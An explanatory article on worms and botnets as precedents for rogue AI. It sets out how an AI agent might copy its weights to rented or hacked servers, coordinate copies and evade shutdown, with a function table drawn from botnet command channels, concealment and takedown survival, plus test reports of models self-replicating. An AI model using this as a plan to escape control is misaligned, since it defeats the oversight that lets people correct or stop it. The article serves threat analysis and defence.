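# Self-propagating malware and botnets as precedents for rogue AI

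## Worms, botnets and rogue AI: what is being compared

Malware is software that works against the interests of the person whose computer it runs on. Some malware copies itself from one computer to the next, and some lets a stranger control an infected computer for months or years. Since the Morris worm of 1988, the first to disrupt computers on a wide scale, defenders have analyzed such programs and published detailed accounts of how they spread, how their authors controlled them and what, if anything, stopped them. Researchers concerned with rogue AI, meaning an AI agent that keeps itself running outside the control of any developer or owner, now read these accounts too. They see such malware as the closest existing parallel because it persists on machines whose owners want it gone.

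### Viruses, worms and bots

The classic categories sort malware largely by how it copies itself. A 2013 guide to malware incidents from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a virus as malware that inserts copies of itself into other programs or data files. A virus often does nothing until a person opens the file. A worm is self-contained and copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help, typically through a flaw in a network service on the target machine. A Trojan horse does not copy itself and gets in by appearing harmless. NIST added that these categories had lost much of their practical use because most attacks by then combined several methods and responders followed the same procedure for all of them. The terms are still useful for describing a program's abilities, and one program can have several.

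"Worm" refers to how a program spreads, while a bot is an infected machine that takes remote orders. A botnet is a network of bots under one controller. The operator is the person or group in control, though much of the technical literature, including *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), uses the term "botmaster". The operator sends the bots orders and updates through a command-and-control (C2) channel, which can run through a central server, the bots themselves or a mixture of the two. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (2023) describes C2 as the only way to control the bots in a botnet, so an operator who loses the channel loses control of the network, even if every machine stays infected.

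A worm does not need an operator, and some operators build botnets without worms by paying others to infect machines. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) describes this practice and says that operators then commonly rent out the finished network or its services. It includes marketing as a stage in a botnet's life cycle. Loaders, which are malware used to install other malware, often for paying customers, are part of the same trade.

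### One infection, from entry to removal

Technical accounts often divide the life of a botnet into five phases, and *Taking Control* (2018) gives a typical version. In the first phase, malicious code gets into a machine, such as a home computer. The owner may visit a web page that an attacker has altered to exploit a flaw in the browser, or a worm may enter through a network service while nobody is using the computer. The computer is still only a potential bot. In the second phase, that code acts as a loader, downloading and running further malware that turns the computer into a bot.

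The new bot then contacts its C2 server, a step known as rallying. *Network Security Modelling with Distributional Data* (2022) explains that firewalls generally stop an operator from contacting the machine from outside, so the malware carries instructions for making the connection from inside. The bot rallies again each time the computer restarts. Every infected machine therefore holds some means of finding its controller, and a defender who recovers it from one machine learns something about where the others will connect.

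The bot then sends spam, joins in flooding a website with traffic, passes on stolen data or searches for other machines to infect. Meanwhile, the operator maintains the network, which is the fifth phase and requires someone's attention. Maintenance includes sending new versions of the malware and new cryptographic keys. *Review of Peer-to-Peer Botnets and Detection Mechanisms* (2022) adds moving the C2 servers and, in networks without a central server, replacing important machines that defenders have found and removed.

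The five-phase cycle ends there, with the operator still in control. NIST's guide for defenders describes how to end an infection. The first step is detection, in which defenders notice the malware, confirm what it is and identify the infected machines. Containment stops further spread and damage, if necessary by shutting down the service that the malware exploits or disconnecting machines from the network. Eradication removes the malware, which in difficult cases means reinstalling the operating system and restoring the data from a clean backup. A machine that has been cleaned but not patched can catch the same worm again. During recovery, defenders lift the restrictions, though NIST advises keeping them until so few machines remain infected or vulnerable that a new outbreak would have little effect.

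NIST wrote for organisations that control their own computers. A botnet's machines may belong to many thousands of strangers in dozens of countries, few of whom know that their computers are infected. Defenders therefore often settle for a takedown, a coordinated operation that cuts the operator off from the infected machines but may leave the malware on them.

### What "rogue AI" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can plan and act over many steps. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers stored in files, encode what it has learned. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

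The threat is that such an agent obtains computers, copies itself onto them and avoids shutdown. It might rent the computers with money it has earned or stolen, or break into them. It then transfers its weights and supporting software, and starts the copy. If a cloud provider closes one account or an owner wipes one server, copies elsewhere keep running and can make more, and nobody can turn them all off at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the threat in much the same way but cautions that some such systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

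The framing comes from *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. It treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Their abilities were already known as autonomous replication and adaptation, a term *The Closing Window* traces to a 2023 paper by Kinniment and colleagues. OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed related models, which they called "model autonomy" and "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares them and finds that they share acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement as main ingredients. The developers have since given replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but dropped it from those thresholds in 2026,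 and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

A self-copying AI is not necessarily rogue. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI worm that a person deploys on purpose from an agent that replicates on its own initiative. An AI worm under a criminal's control is still malware with a human operator, but it becomes rogue AI when that control ends. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists three ways operators could lose control of an agent built for hacking: its goals diverge from theirs, an adversary hijacks it, or several agents interact in ways nobody foresaw. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it does not need to steal its weights from the developer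 to copy itself.

Air and colleagues also separate capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. Three months later Air and colleagues reported models that broke into deliberately vulnerable servers, installed working copies of an open-weight model there and, in some runs, had those copies attack the next server. That route needs no identity check but needs a badly defended machine with the right hardware. There is much less evidence on propensity. Some models have tried to copy themselves in tests that gave them a particular reason to, but the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations as of December 2025.

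### The same history, opposite conclusions

People who disagree about rogue AI cite malware as a precedent with equal confidence. Ee and colleagues open with the Morris worm and warn of a second "Morris moment", in which a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) confronts institutions as unprepared as those of 1988. They also imagine a rogue population of these agents as a "next-gen botnet" that runs on AI chips instead of household devices, and point out that large botnets have stayed active for years despite aggressive enforcement.

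*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) uses the same precedents to argue the opposite. Rohlf calls worms "prior art" for self-replicating code and describes their history as one of decline. Internet-wide outbreaks were common until the 2010s, then became rare as defences improved and attackers found better uses for the flaws that worms had exploited. He concluded from this, and from the limits of models at the time, that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. Part of that argument no longer holds, because it assumed that no existing model could exploit software in the way required. The historical part doesn't depend on what models can do, though Rohlf conceded that nothing in the technology had made new worms impossible.

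The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Rohlf is writing about spreading, which became harder, while Ee and colleagues are writing about persistence, which botnets managed for years by other means. Whether "malware" in general succeeded or failed therefore depends on which example one chooses.

Cybercrime research uses the precedent in a third way. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a 2026 scenario study, starts from the fact that most cybercrime is already highly automated or relies on ready-made parts, and examines what semi-autonomous agents would add. Its most extreme scenario, a criminal gang in a box, is explicitly meant as a way of looking at present trends, not as a prediction. Botnets already run day and night without anyone typing commands into each machine, so the new element would be the agents' decision-making rather than automation itself.

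*Signals in the Noise* (2026) resists the comparison more firmly and calls a rogue agent a fundamentally novel category of threat actor. Old worms are still worth studying because a rogue agent, like a botnet, would run on physical machines that other people own, and much of what a botnet has to do follows from that fact alone.

### What a precedent can support

Malware has to call out through a firewall however clever it is, because the firewall is part of its environment. So are restarts, patches, suspicious owners and police with court orders, and an AI agent on somebody else's server would face them too. What we can infer most soundly from the malware record is therefore which functions a persistent network has to perform.

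| Function | In worms and botnets | For a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading | Reaching new machines | Renting or breaking into machines that can run the model |
| Command | Carrying orders and updates to the bots | Keeping scattered copies working towards the same end |
| Variation | Making each copy look different to detection software | Changing tools and methods as defenders learn them |
| Concealment | Keeping owners and defenders from noticing | Hiding large file transfers and heavy processor use |
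| Upkeep | Replacing lost servers, machines and code, and paying for it all | Doing the operator's work without an operator |
| Inheritance | Letting code or infected machines outlive their first operator | Running on, or passing to new users, after the original deployer has gone |
| Removal | Surviving clean-up and takedown | Surviving a search for every copy |

Ee and colleagues arrive at a similar list by considering what an AI agent would do. Their five "core tactics" are running infrastructure, coordinating copies, acquiring computing power and money, evading detection and shutdown, and adapting. The overlap is only mild support for the scheme, since they drew on the security field's existing frameworks. An agent on its own would have to acquire computing power and improve itself, whereas a botnet gets computing power from its victims as a by-product of infection and improvements from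 its developers.

The record also shows where and how defenders broke a function. A successful takedown proves that a particular design had a weak point that people with particular powers could reach, but the next design may not have the same one.

The record of past malware cannot provide a base rate for survival. Estimating what share of rogue agents would survive for a year would require a count of attempts, and nobody has one even for malware. Worms that die out after a few machines leave little to write up, and infections that no one notices leave nothing. The published cases therefore over-represent programs that spread far enough to attract attention and were then caught.

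Even a complete record of past worms and botnets would describe a different kind of software from rogue AI. Traditional worms carry attack methods written in advance, as *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes, while a language model can examine each target and look for a weakness specific to it. Patching one hole stops a worm that exploits only that hole, but is less effective against an AI that can look for another. AI agents may still spread less successfully than past malware, because the models they run on can be much larger and need more powerful hardware. The main file of WannaCry, a 2017 worm, took up about 3.6 megabytes. The largest model that Air and colleagues had their agents copy took up about 119 gigabytes, some 33,000 times as much, and needed two data-centre processors to run. Most of the machines in the old botnets could not have held it.

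Botnets also differ from rogue AI in that they have human operators. When a botnet recovers from a takedown, people set up the new servers and send out the new code, so its recovery reflects their work as much as the software. A rogue agent would have to do that work itself or persuade someone else to do it. Until it can, its prospects are worse than the long lives of well-run botnets suggest. But relying on operators is also a weakness, because they can go to prison. Rohlf, despite his scepticism, expects the threat of arrest to do little against an agent, because "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

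## How worms spread and what slows them

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) points out that the worm had no command channel, so Morris could not track or recall it. Within hours it had overloaded machines at universities and laboratories across the United States. The worm contained no code to destroy data, and the harm came from the number of copies.

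### The Morris worm's routes of entry

The worm could run only on VAX machines and Sun 3 workstations that used a version of Unix derived from Berkeley's. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how a team at MIT took the worm apart and found several ways it could get into a computer. One was through a testing feature of the mail program sendmail, which let an outsider send commands in place of an address. Many suppliers had left this feature switched on. Another was to overrun a block of memory in finger, a service that provides information about a computer's users. This attack worked only on VAX machines.

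The remaining routes relied more on people's habits than on faulty programs. Many computers kept lists of trusted machines whose users could log in without a password, and the worm used those lists to move from one machine to another. It also guessed passwords, trying variations on the user's name, then 432 words it carried, then the computer's own spelling dictionary (Spafford, 1988, *The Internet Worm Program*). A correct guess often opened the same person's accounts on other computers.

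After each break-in, a short program fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine. The new copy searched its host's files for more targets, such as trusted machines, mail-forwarding addresses and network gateways. Few of the possible internet addresses were in use in 1988, so trying them at random would mostly have failed.

### Why infected machines stalled

One copy per machine would have been enough, and hard to notice, so each new copy checked for another on the same computer. If it found one, a random draw decided which of the two would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Spafford thought this exception was probably there to stop defenders from killing the worm with a decoy that answered the check. In a later paper, *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), he called the exception the likely main cause of the overload.

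Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on faults in the worm's check for other copies. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other could miss one another. On a slow machine, the exchange between two copies could time out, leaving both running. The extra copies added to the load, which made the check more likely to fail again. Even a copy selected to quit went on attacking other machines and guessing passwords for a while first. The code doesn't show how much each fault contributed, but the overload built up quickly. Spafford records that the worm reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m. and that within an hour about 100 processes were waiting to run, where fewer than 10 would have been normal.

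The overload also exposed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis regarded reinfection as critical to the worm's eventual failure because it led administrators to look for the cause.

### The response, and the founding of CERT

Staff at Berkeley noticed the unusual load shortly after 10 p.m. Before 6 a.m. one of them, Keith Bostic, had circulated a fix for sendmail and suggested renaming the compiler, which the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine. Renaming the compiler blocked every route, but the sendmail fix alone left the others open, and by mid-afternoon staff at Purdue University had found the worm back on machines they had patched. Fixes for both sendmail and finger went out that evening, and by the following morning teams at MIT and Berkeley had each reconstructed the worm's source code.

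Distributing the remedies took longer than finding them, because many sites had disconnected from the network or shut down their mail. Eichin and Rochlis found that full disconnection kept the worm out but shutting down mail did not, since the worm had other routes. Either step cut administrators off from instructions. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning with three precautions at 3:34 a.m., but it took more than a day to get through. Most machines were back online by 8 November, though monitors recorded occasional infection attempts until early December.

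The defenders had been an informal network of people who knew one another. At a review meeting on 8 November they recommended a permanent crisis centre, but DARPA, the US defence research agency, set one up only after a separate break-in to a military network on 29 November. This was the Computer Emergency Response Team, later known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. It was originally responsible for only two networks, Arpanet and the military's MILnet. Orman writes that it became a trusted clearinghouse for reports of flaws and fixes but had no power over how companies wrote their software.

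### Where "10% of the internet" came from

Popular accounts often say that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. The figure comes from a television interview at MIT on the second evening, in which staff estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the university's 2,000 machines. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked alongside them, call the estimate "a pure guess". Some reporters applied the percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet and explained what they had done, while others just reported at least 6,000 infections.

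Spafford estimated that the worm infected less than 5% of computers, and Orman estimated 5% or more. Both estimates are roughly consistent with about 3,000 machines, but neither source gives a count. Orman says no one systematically mapped the worm's spread, so it is still unclear which route of entry caused most of the infections.

### Code Red and the logistic curve

Researchers had much better data on Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. It picked internet addresses at random and tried to exploit the same flaw at each one. In the version first seen on 13 July, a bug started the random number generator from a fixed value, so copies on different machines worked through the same lists of addresses and the worm didn't spread far. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and spread very quickly.

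A standard model of epidemics describes that growth. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and I the number infected so far. K is the number of others that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all of them are still clean. Then

dI/dt = K · I · (1 − I/N)

The left side is the rate of new infections. K · I is what that rate would be if every target were still clean, and the bracket is the share of targets that are still clean. Early on, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of infections doubles every (ln 2)/K hours. Growth is fastest when half the machines are infected. After that, the curve flattens because more and more attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

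Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted this curve to the hourly number of probes arriving at one organisation in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). They obtained a K of 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and Shannon counted 359,104 infected machines from traffic at two research sites in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (2001). If we take this count as N, the time from one infected machine to half of them is ln(N − 1)/K = 12.8/1.8 = 7.1 hours.

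The observed times agree well with the model. Moore and Shannon date the start to about 10:00 UTC, and the midpoint of the fitted curve falls at 16:54, about 6.9 hours later. Staniford and colleagues gave a rougher estimate of more than 300,000 vulnerable machines, but using 300,000 shortens the predicted time by only six minutes because the time depends on the logarithm of N. The model also implies a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. Moore and Shannon measured more than 2,000, but their data has a gap near the peak.

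The model fits well considering how crude it is. It assumes that every infected machine attacks at the same rate and that nobody patches or cleans any machines during the outbreak. Those assumptions are tolerable over a single day, but not for a worm that lasts for months, because the rate of removal then matters as much as the rate of infection.

### Why uniform software helps a worm

K depends partly on how common the vulnerable software is. The internet of 2001 had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if N machines were vulnerable, a randomly chosen address belonged to one of them with probability N divided by 4.3 billion. K is that probability times the number of addresses each copy tries per hour. For Code Red, the values of K and N imply that each copy tried about six addresses a second.

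If twice as many machines run the same flawed program, each infected machine finds new victims twice as fast, and the number of infected machines doubles in half the time. Staniford and colleagues therefore expected worm writers to concentrate on widely used services that mostly run the same software.

The Morris worm had already prompted an argument over software diversity. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that "diversity is good", since the worm was built for two types of machine and most computers on the 1988 internet were never in danger. Spafford opposed promoting incompatible software as a defence. He thought it would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to help. Shared software and expertise had allowed people across the country to work on the same cure. Both points can be right, because diversity limits how far a worm spreads before anyone reacts, while common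 systems make the reaction faster. Which matters more depends on whether people have time to react.

### Slammer

A worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The doubling time of another worm, Code Red, was about 160 times as long.

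Slammer had fewer potential victims than Code Red but spread faster because it did not wait for a reply before trying the next address. Each copy could send attacks as fast as its machine's processor and network connection allowed. When they announced their findings, the researchers reported at least 75,000 victims. With that figure, the formula for K implies up to about 4,700 attempts a second from each machine.

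Months before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues had warned of worms that could infect most of their targets within 15 minutes, but the worm they simulated used a list of 10,000 targets prepared in advance. Slammer was faster and chose its targets at random. The first partial fix for the 1988 worm arrived about 13 hours after its release. A response that slow to Code Red would have come after it had infected most of its targets. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) judged human response ineffective against Slammer in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. Only patches and filters already in place could have protected a machine.

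### What ends an outbreak

The simplest limit on a worm's spread is the number of vulnerable machines. Code Red had found most of the vulnerable servers by the evening of 19 July, and its growth had nearly stopped before midnight UTC, when it was programmed to stop spreading. A few machines with wrong clocks kept it going until 1 August, when it was programmed to start spreading again.

By the August outbreak, patching had slowed the worm's spread. Staniford and colleagues measured a K of about 0.7. Because the code was the same, they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of July's. The doubling time rose from 23 minutes to about an hour. Patching a machine therefore also helps protect unpatched ones, because it slows the worm's search for them.

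Cleaning a machine without patching it achieves much less. Code Red existed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it, but Moore and Shannon report that many machines were reinfected while their owners were trying to install the patch. The worm even infected Microsoft's update site.

Filtering blocks a worm's traffic before it reaches a vulnerable program. Orman considers the firewall the biggest security change since the Morris worm, and argues that Morris's design would have had trouble moving between organisations by 2003 because a new victim could no longer connect back to the machine attacking it to fetch the rest of the code. But filters have gaps. Nimda, a September 2001 worm, spread in at least five ways, including email, which many firewalls let through.

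Congestion slows a worm even when defenders do nothing. Copies of Slammer on the same network link shared its capacity, so they slowed each other down as the link filled. But congestion is poor protection because the same traffic disrupts other users.

Finally, a worm's authors fix its methods of attack before release. Nazario, Anderson and colleagues (2001) observed in *The Future of Internet Worms* that most worms of the time made identical copies of themselves, and that all known ones carried their full set of attacks. Supporting more methods or types of machine made the program larger. Morris's worm could use finger to break into a VAX but not a Sun. Spafford reckoned that a programmer could have written the missing part in a few hours, but no copy of the worm could write it. Once defenders had closed the known routes, a worm kept trying them until the infected machines went offline or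 someone cleaned them. Nimda's five methods gave defenders more routes to close, but still a finite number.

### Shai-Hulud: spreading through stolen credentials

Worms that exploit network flaws kept appearing after Slammer, with Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017 among the best known. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread differently, by infecting packages in npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. Much modern software depends on hundreds of such packages, many maintained by volunteers.

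When a developer installed an infected package, the Shai-Hulud worm searched the computer for credentials, including the access tokens that let maintainers publish to npm without typing a password. It then used those tokens to publish infected versions of the developer's other packages. Anyone who installed one of these could become the next source of infection. The worm also copied stolen credentials into public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where other attackers could find them.

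The npm registry accepted the worm's uploads because the tokens were genuine, much as computers in 1988 had accepted logins from machines on their trusted lists. Spreading this way required no flaw in npm's software, so a patch could not prevent it. Developers had to revoke their tokens and replace every other credential that the worm might have taken.

The registry gave defenders a central place to act against the worm, which they had lacked with Code Red. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that showed known signs of the worm. That ended the first wave but left other maintainers' long-lived tokens valid. A modified version appeared in November 2025, infected hundreds more packages and exposed credentials in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. It ran before installation finished rather than afterwards, and in some cases tried to delete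 the user's files if it could not steal or publish anything. On 9 December npm revoked its older type of token, which had no expiry date.

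## How infected machines find their controller, and the fight over Conficker's domains

Defenders could act against Shai-Hulud through npm because every infected package passed through that one registry. A botnet with a central C2 server has a similar weak point because every bot carries that server's address. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) describes this fixed meeting place as a botnet's weakest link. If the server goes down or network providers block its address, the operator can lose every bot at once.

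Operators can make the server harder to block by giving the bots a domain name, like those websites use, instead of a numerical address. The owner of a domain name can point it to a different server at any time, and some operators did so constantly, a technique known as fast flux. But the name stayed the same, so defenders blocked it.

### How a DGA works

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) replaces a fixed domain name with a list that changes every day. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, used one. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009), a report from the research institute SRI International, describes it in detail. Each infected machine got the date from a well-known website, such as Google or Yahoo, and used it as the starting value for a random number generator, which always produces the same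 sequence from the same starting value. Conficker turned the numbers into short strings of letters and added an ending such as .com or .org. Every machine therefore computed the same 250 names on the same day, tried them all and requested a file to run from any server it found.

The operator could do the same calculation in advance, register one of the next day's names and point it to a server. Losing that name mattered little because the bots would calculate a new list the day after.

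Defenders who recovered the rule from a copy of the worm could also compute the lists months ahead and register the names first. They could then point the names to a sinkhole, a server of their own, and see which machines connected. By March 2009, Porras and colleagues had recorded 4.7 million internet addresses for Conficker's first version and 6.7 million for its second. Because one computer can have several addresses over time, they estimated that fewer than 1 million machines were active with the first version and fewer than 3 million with the second. Other estimates ran as high as 15 million machines.

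A sinkhole could count Conficker's bots but not command them, because the worm ran only files that its authors had signed. They first computed a hash of each update, a number M that changes if anyone alters the file, and encrypted the file with M as the key. They then computed a signature

S = M^d mod N

using a secret number d. Every bot carried N and a matching public number e, from which it recovered M = S^e mod N. It decrypted the file with M, computed the hash again and discarded the file if the two values differed. Without d, nobody else could produce a valid signature for a new file, so defenders who held the right domain still couldn't send the bots an order to uninstall the worm.

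### Five versions in five months

Four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used, but many owners had not installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm. It reports that about 3,000 infected machines an hour were probing SRI's monitoring network on 20 November, rising to 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning.

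Researchers named the versions differently, and Microsoft's "D" is SRI's "C". The table uses SRI's letters.

| Version | First seen | Candidate domains a day | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250, with 5 endings | Spread through the Windows flaw |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250, with 8 endings | Spread through USB drives and weak passwords |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Same as B | Accepted signed programs sent directly to the machine |
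| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000, with about 110 endings | Passed updates from bot to bot |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None | Installed other criminals' malware on C machines |

Version B used different starting values, so its list did not overlap with A's, and defenders had 500 names to deal with each day. Version B also used the MD6 hash method, which its inventors had published only about two months earlier. The Rendon Group took this as a sign that the author was following security research closely. As of mid-2010, nobody had publicly identified the author or established whether there was more than one.

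### The Working Group

Defenders had recently tried the same approach on a smaller scale. When the servers controlling the Srizbi spam botnet went offline in late 2008, the security firm FireEye registered the domain names that Srizbi's bots would try next. This kept the botnet's operators out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford the registrations and the operators regained control.

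The effort against Conficker nearly ended the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives a chronology from inside ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. In January 2009 a company called Support Intelligence was registering about 500 names a day, largely at its own expense, and asked ICANN for help with the cost. On 3 February ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several security researchers met in Atlanta with the three companies that ran the registries for all the domain endings that version A used. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, so it can withhold a name without anyone buying it. The registries agreed to block Conficker's names, and ICANN waived its fees. China's registry, which the organisers had expected to be difficult, also agreed quickly.

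The Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February. It had already secured all of Conficker's domain names for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. Version B++ appeared four days later. Porras and colleagues found that it changed only 3 of version B's 297 routines but added about 39, some of which let the author send a signed program straight to an infected machine without using a domain.

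Version C was a much larger rewrite. But machines running A or B could normally get a replacement for their blocked channel only from the domains that the group was blocking. A rogue AI whose copies could choose new meeting places would have a similar problem, because any copy that missed the message about a change would keep going to the old place.

Conficker's author was able to upgrade machines to version C because the defenders made mistakes. Some machines had upgraded by 5 March, and more followed on 10 and 17 March, when the defenders failed to register names on their list. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one passage and three in another, and blames mostly human error. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. CAIDA, a group that studies internet traffic, found that the number of machines using C's bot-to-bot channel peaked on 17 March. SRI knew of no version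 A machine that had upgraded.

### Blocking 50,000 names a day

Version C was due to start using its longer list of domains on 1 April. That left the group less than a month to enlist the registries for about 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. SecurityWeek notes that country registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and are often subject to local law. Some refused to act without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a day's delay is a problem when the list changes daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Most registries eventually cooperated, and by late March the group's mailing list had at least 300 people.

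The group also had to check names generated by Conficker that were already registered, to see whether their owners were legitimate. One belonged to Southwest Airlines. Millions of bots were due to contact that name on 13 March and might have overwhelmed the airline's website, so the company redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes. Afilias, which ran the registry for .info and several country domains, had blocked more than 300,000 names before 1 April, according to *Conficker*, an article on the news site InternetNews. Afilias expected the total to pass a million within the year.

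Each version C bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, chosen at random, and did so once a day. Symantec suggested that the author wanted to avoid a flood of connections, since few servers could handle millions of bots at once. If the operator holds k of the day's names, the share of bots that find at least one of them is very close to

1 − (1 − 500/50,000)^k = 1 − 0.99^k

| Names the operator holds | Share of the list | Share of bots reached that day |
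|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | More than 99% |

Defenders who block 99% of the list therefore leave the operator enough names to reach almost every bot. To keep the operator from reaching even 10% of the bots on a given day, they have to block more than 99.98% of the list. Doing this every day means blocking more than 18 million names a year, while the operator pays only for the names it uses.

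The operator can also reach more bots over time. If each bot draws a fresh sample of names every day, an operator who gets one name past the defenders each day would reach about 26% of the bots directly in 30 days. Symantec put the figure at about a third, which is closer to the 30% found by adding 1% a day without allowing for bots reached more than once. Both figures understate how many bots could receive an update, because version C's bots could also pass it to one another.

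The shorter lists were easier to block but left less room for error. A few mistakes in March did so much damage because each A or B machine tried all 250 of its names, so a single missed name could, in principle, be enough to reach every online machine running that version.

### Why the group called it a partial success

Nothing much happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group writes that the Conficker Working Group had blocked all the domains, but also that a few registries had said blocking them would break their national rules. On 7 April the author sent version E through the bot-to-bot channel instead. It installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten people into paying for it. Version E deleted itself on 3 May, and the author released no further versions.

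Blocking domains could not stop that delivery. In *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), the SRI team reported that defenders had no equivalent way to obstruct the new channel. Botnets that need no server are built on this kind of channel. Version C stopped looking up domains while it held a current update to share with other bots, so the 50,000 names were largely a backup. Some members of the group suspected that the longer list was a decoy meant to use up their time.

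The group had its main success with the older versions, A and B. Almost everyone interviewed thought it had kept the worm's author from regaining control of those machines, which far outnumbered the ones running C. But cleaning the machines went so badly that one member called it an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had version A or B, and some infections lasted for many years. As long as they remained, somebody had to keep blocking the domains. Most members were volunteers with other jobs, many were exhausted, and some country registries had begun to withdraw from the effort against version C. Microsoft later described the outcome as "a partial win for the bad guys", but credited the group with laying the foundation for Microsoft's own botnet takedowns.

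It is unclear how much the group's work contributed to the quiet after May 2009. Several members believed that a determined author would eventually have found another gap in the list, and the Rendon Group doubted that Conficker's author had tried very hard. The publicity may have scared the author off, or the botnet may have been for rent and short of customers. The defence held against the A and B botnet, but it seems to have been tested for only a few months.

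### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers from at least early 2025, had several unrelated ways to find its servers. Its operators hid malware in add-ons for code editors and in npm and Python packages. Like Shai-Hulud, it also spread with stolen credentials, which the operators used to add malicious code to more than 300 GitHub repositories. CrowdStrike, the security company that led the takedown, describes four command-and-control (C2) channels in *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026).

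The malware's operators used Solana, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that many computers hold and nobody can edit afterwards. They wrote server addresses into the memo field of transactions, where infected machines could read them. The malware also used the distributed hash table of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This table is a directory spread across the users' computers, and the malware looked up entries stored under public keys that it carried. A third channel was Google Calendar, where the titles of public events contained part of a server address in encoded form. Finally, the malware connected to ordinary rented servers, which delivered the programs it was to run.

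Conficker's DGA avoided a fixed meeting place by moving the bots to new domain names, but a registry could refuse to issue any of them. Glassworm's bots could keep checking the same places because no registry or hosting company could delete a Solana transaction. Defenders could also read the server addresses posted there, but shutting a server down would achieve little if the operators could publish a new address minutes later. Blocking only the calendar or only the blockchain would have left the bots other places to look.

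CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation therefore struck all four channels at once, at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks malware, had also taken part in the Conficker effort. CrowdStrike does not explain how the three organisations dealt with the two channels that no company controls. It reports that the infected machines can no longer receive orders and now contact an address run by CrowdStrike, so organisations can easily spot them in their network records. The machines' owners still have to remove the malware.

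Earlier action against Glassworm had been piecemeal. ThaiCERT's *GlassWorm Returns with Over 24 Malicious Extensions Targeting Developers via VS Code* describes a new wave of add-ons that appeared after hosting sites had removed previous ones, and whose malware used Google Calendar as a fallback if Solana failed. The operation in May targeted the malware's communication channels instead, but it could not take back credentials the operators had already stolen or prevent anyone from uploading a new add-on. On 2 October 2026, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two malicious themes for a popular code editor that belonged to a group of add-ons linked to Glassworm, with thousands of installations. The date of discovery doesn't establish when the themes were uploaded, and a link to Glassworm doesn't prove that its original operators were responsible.

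## Peer-to-peer botnets and how defenders isolate them

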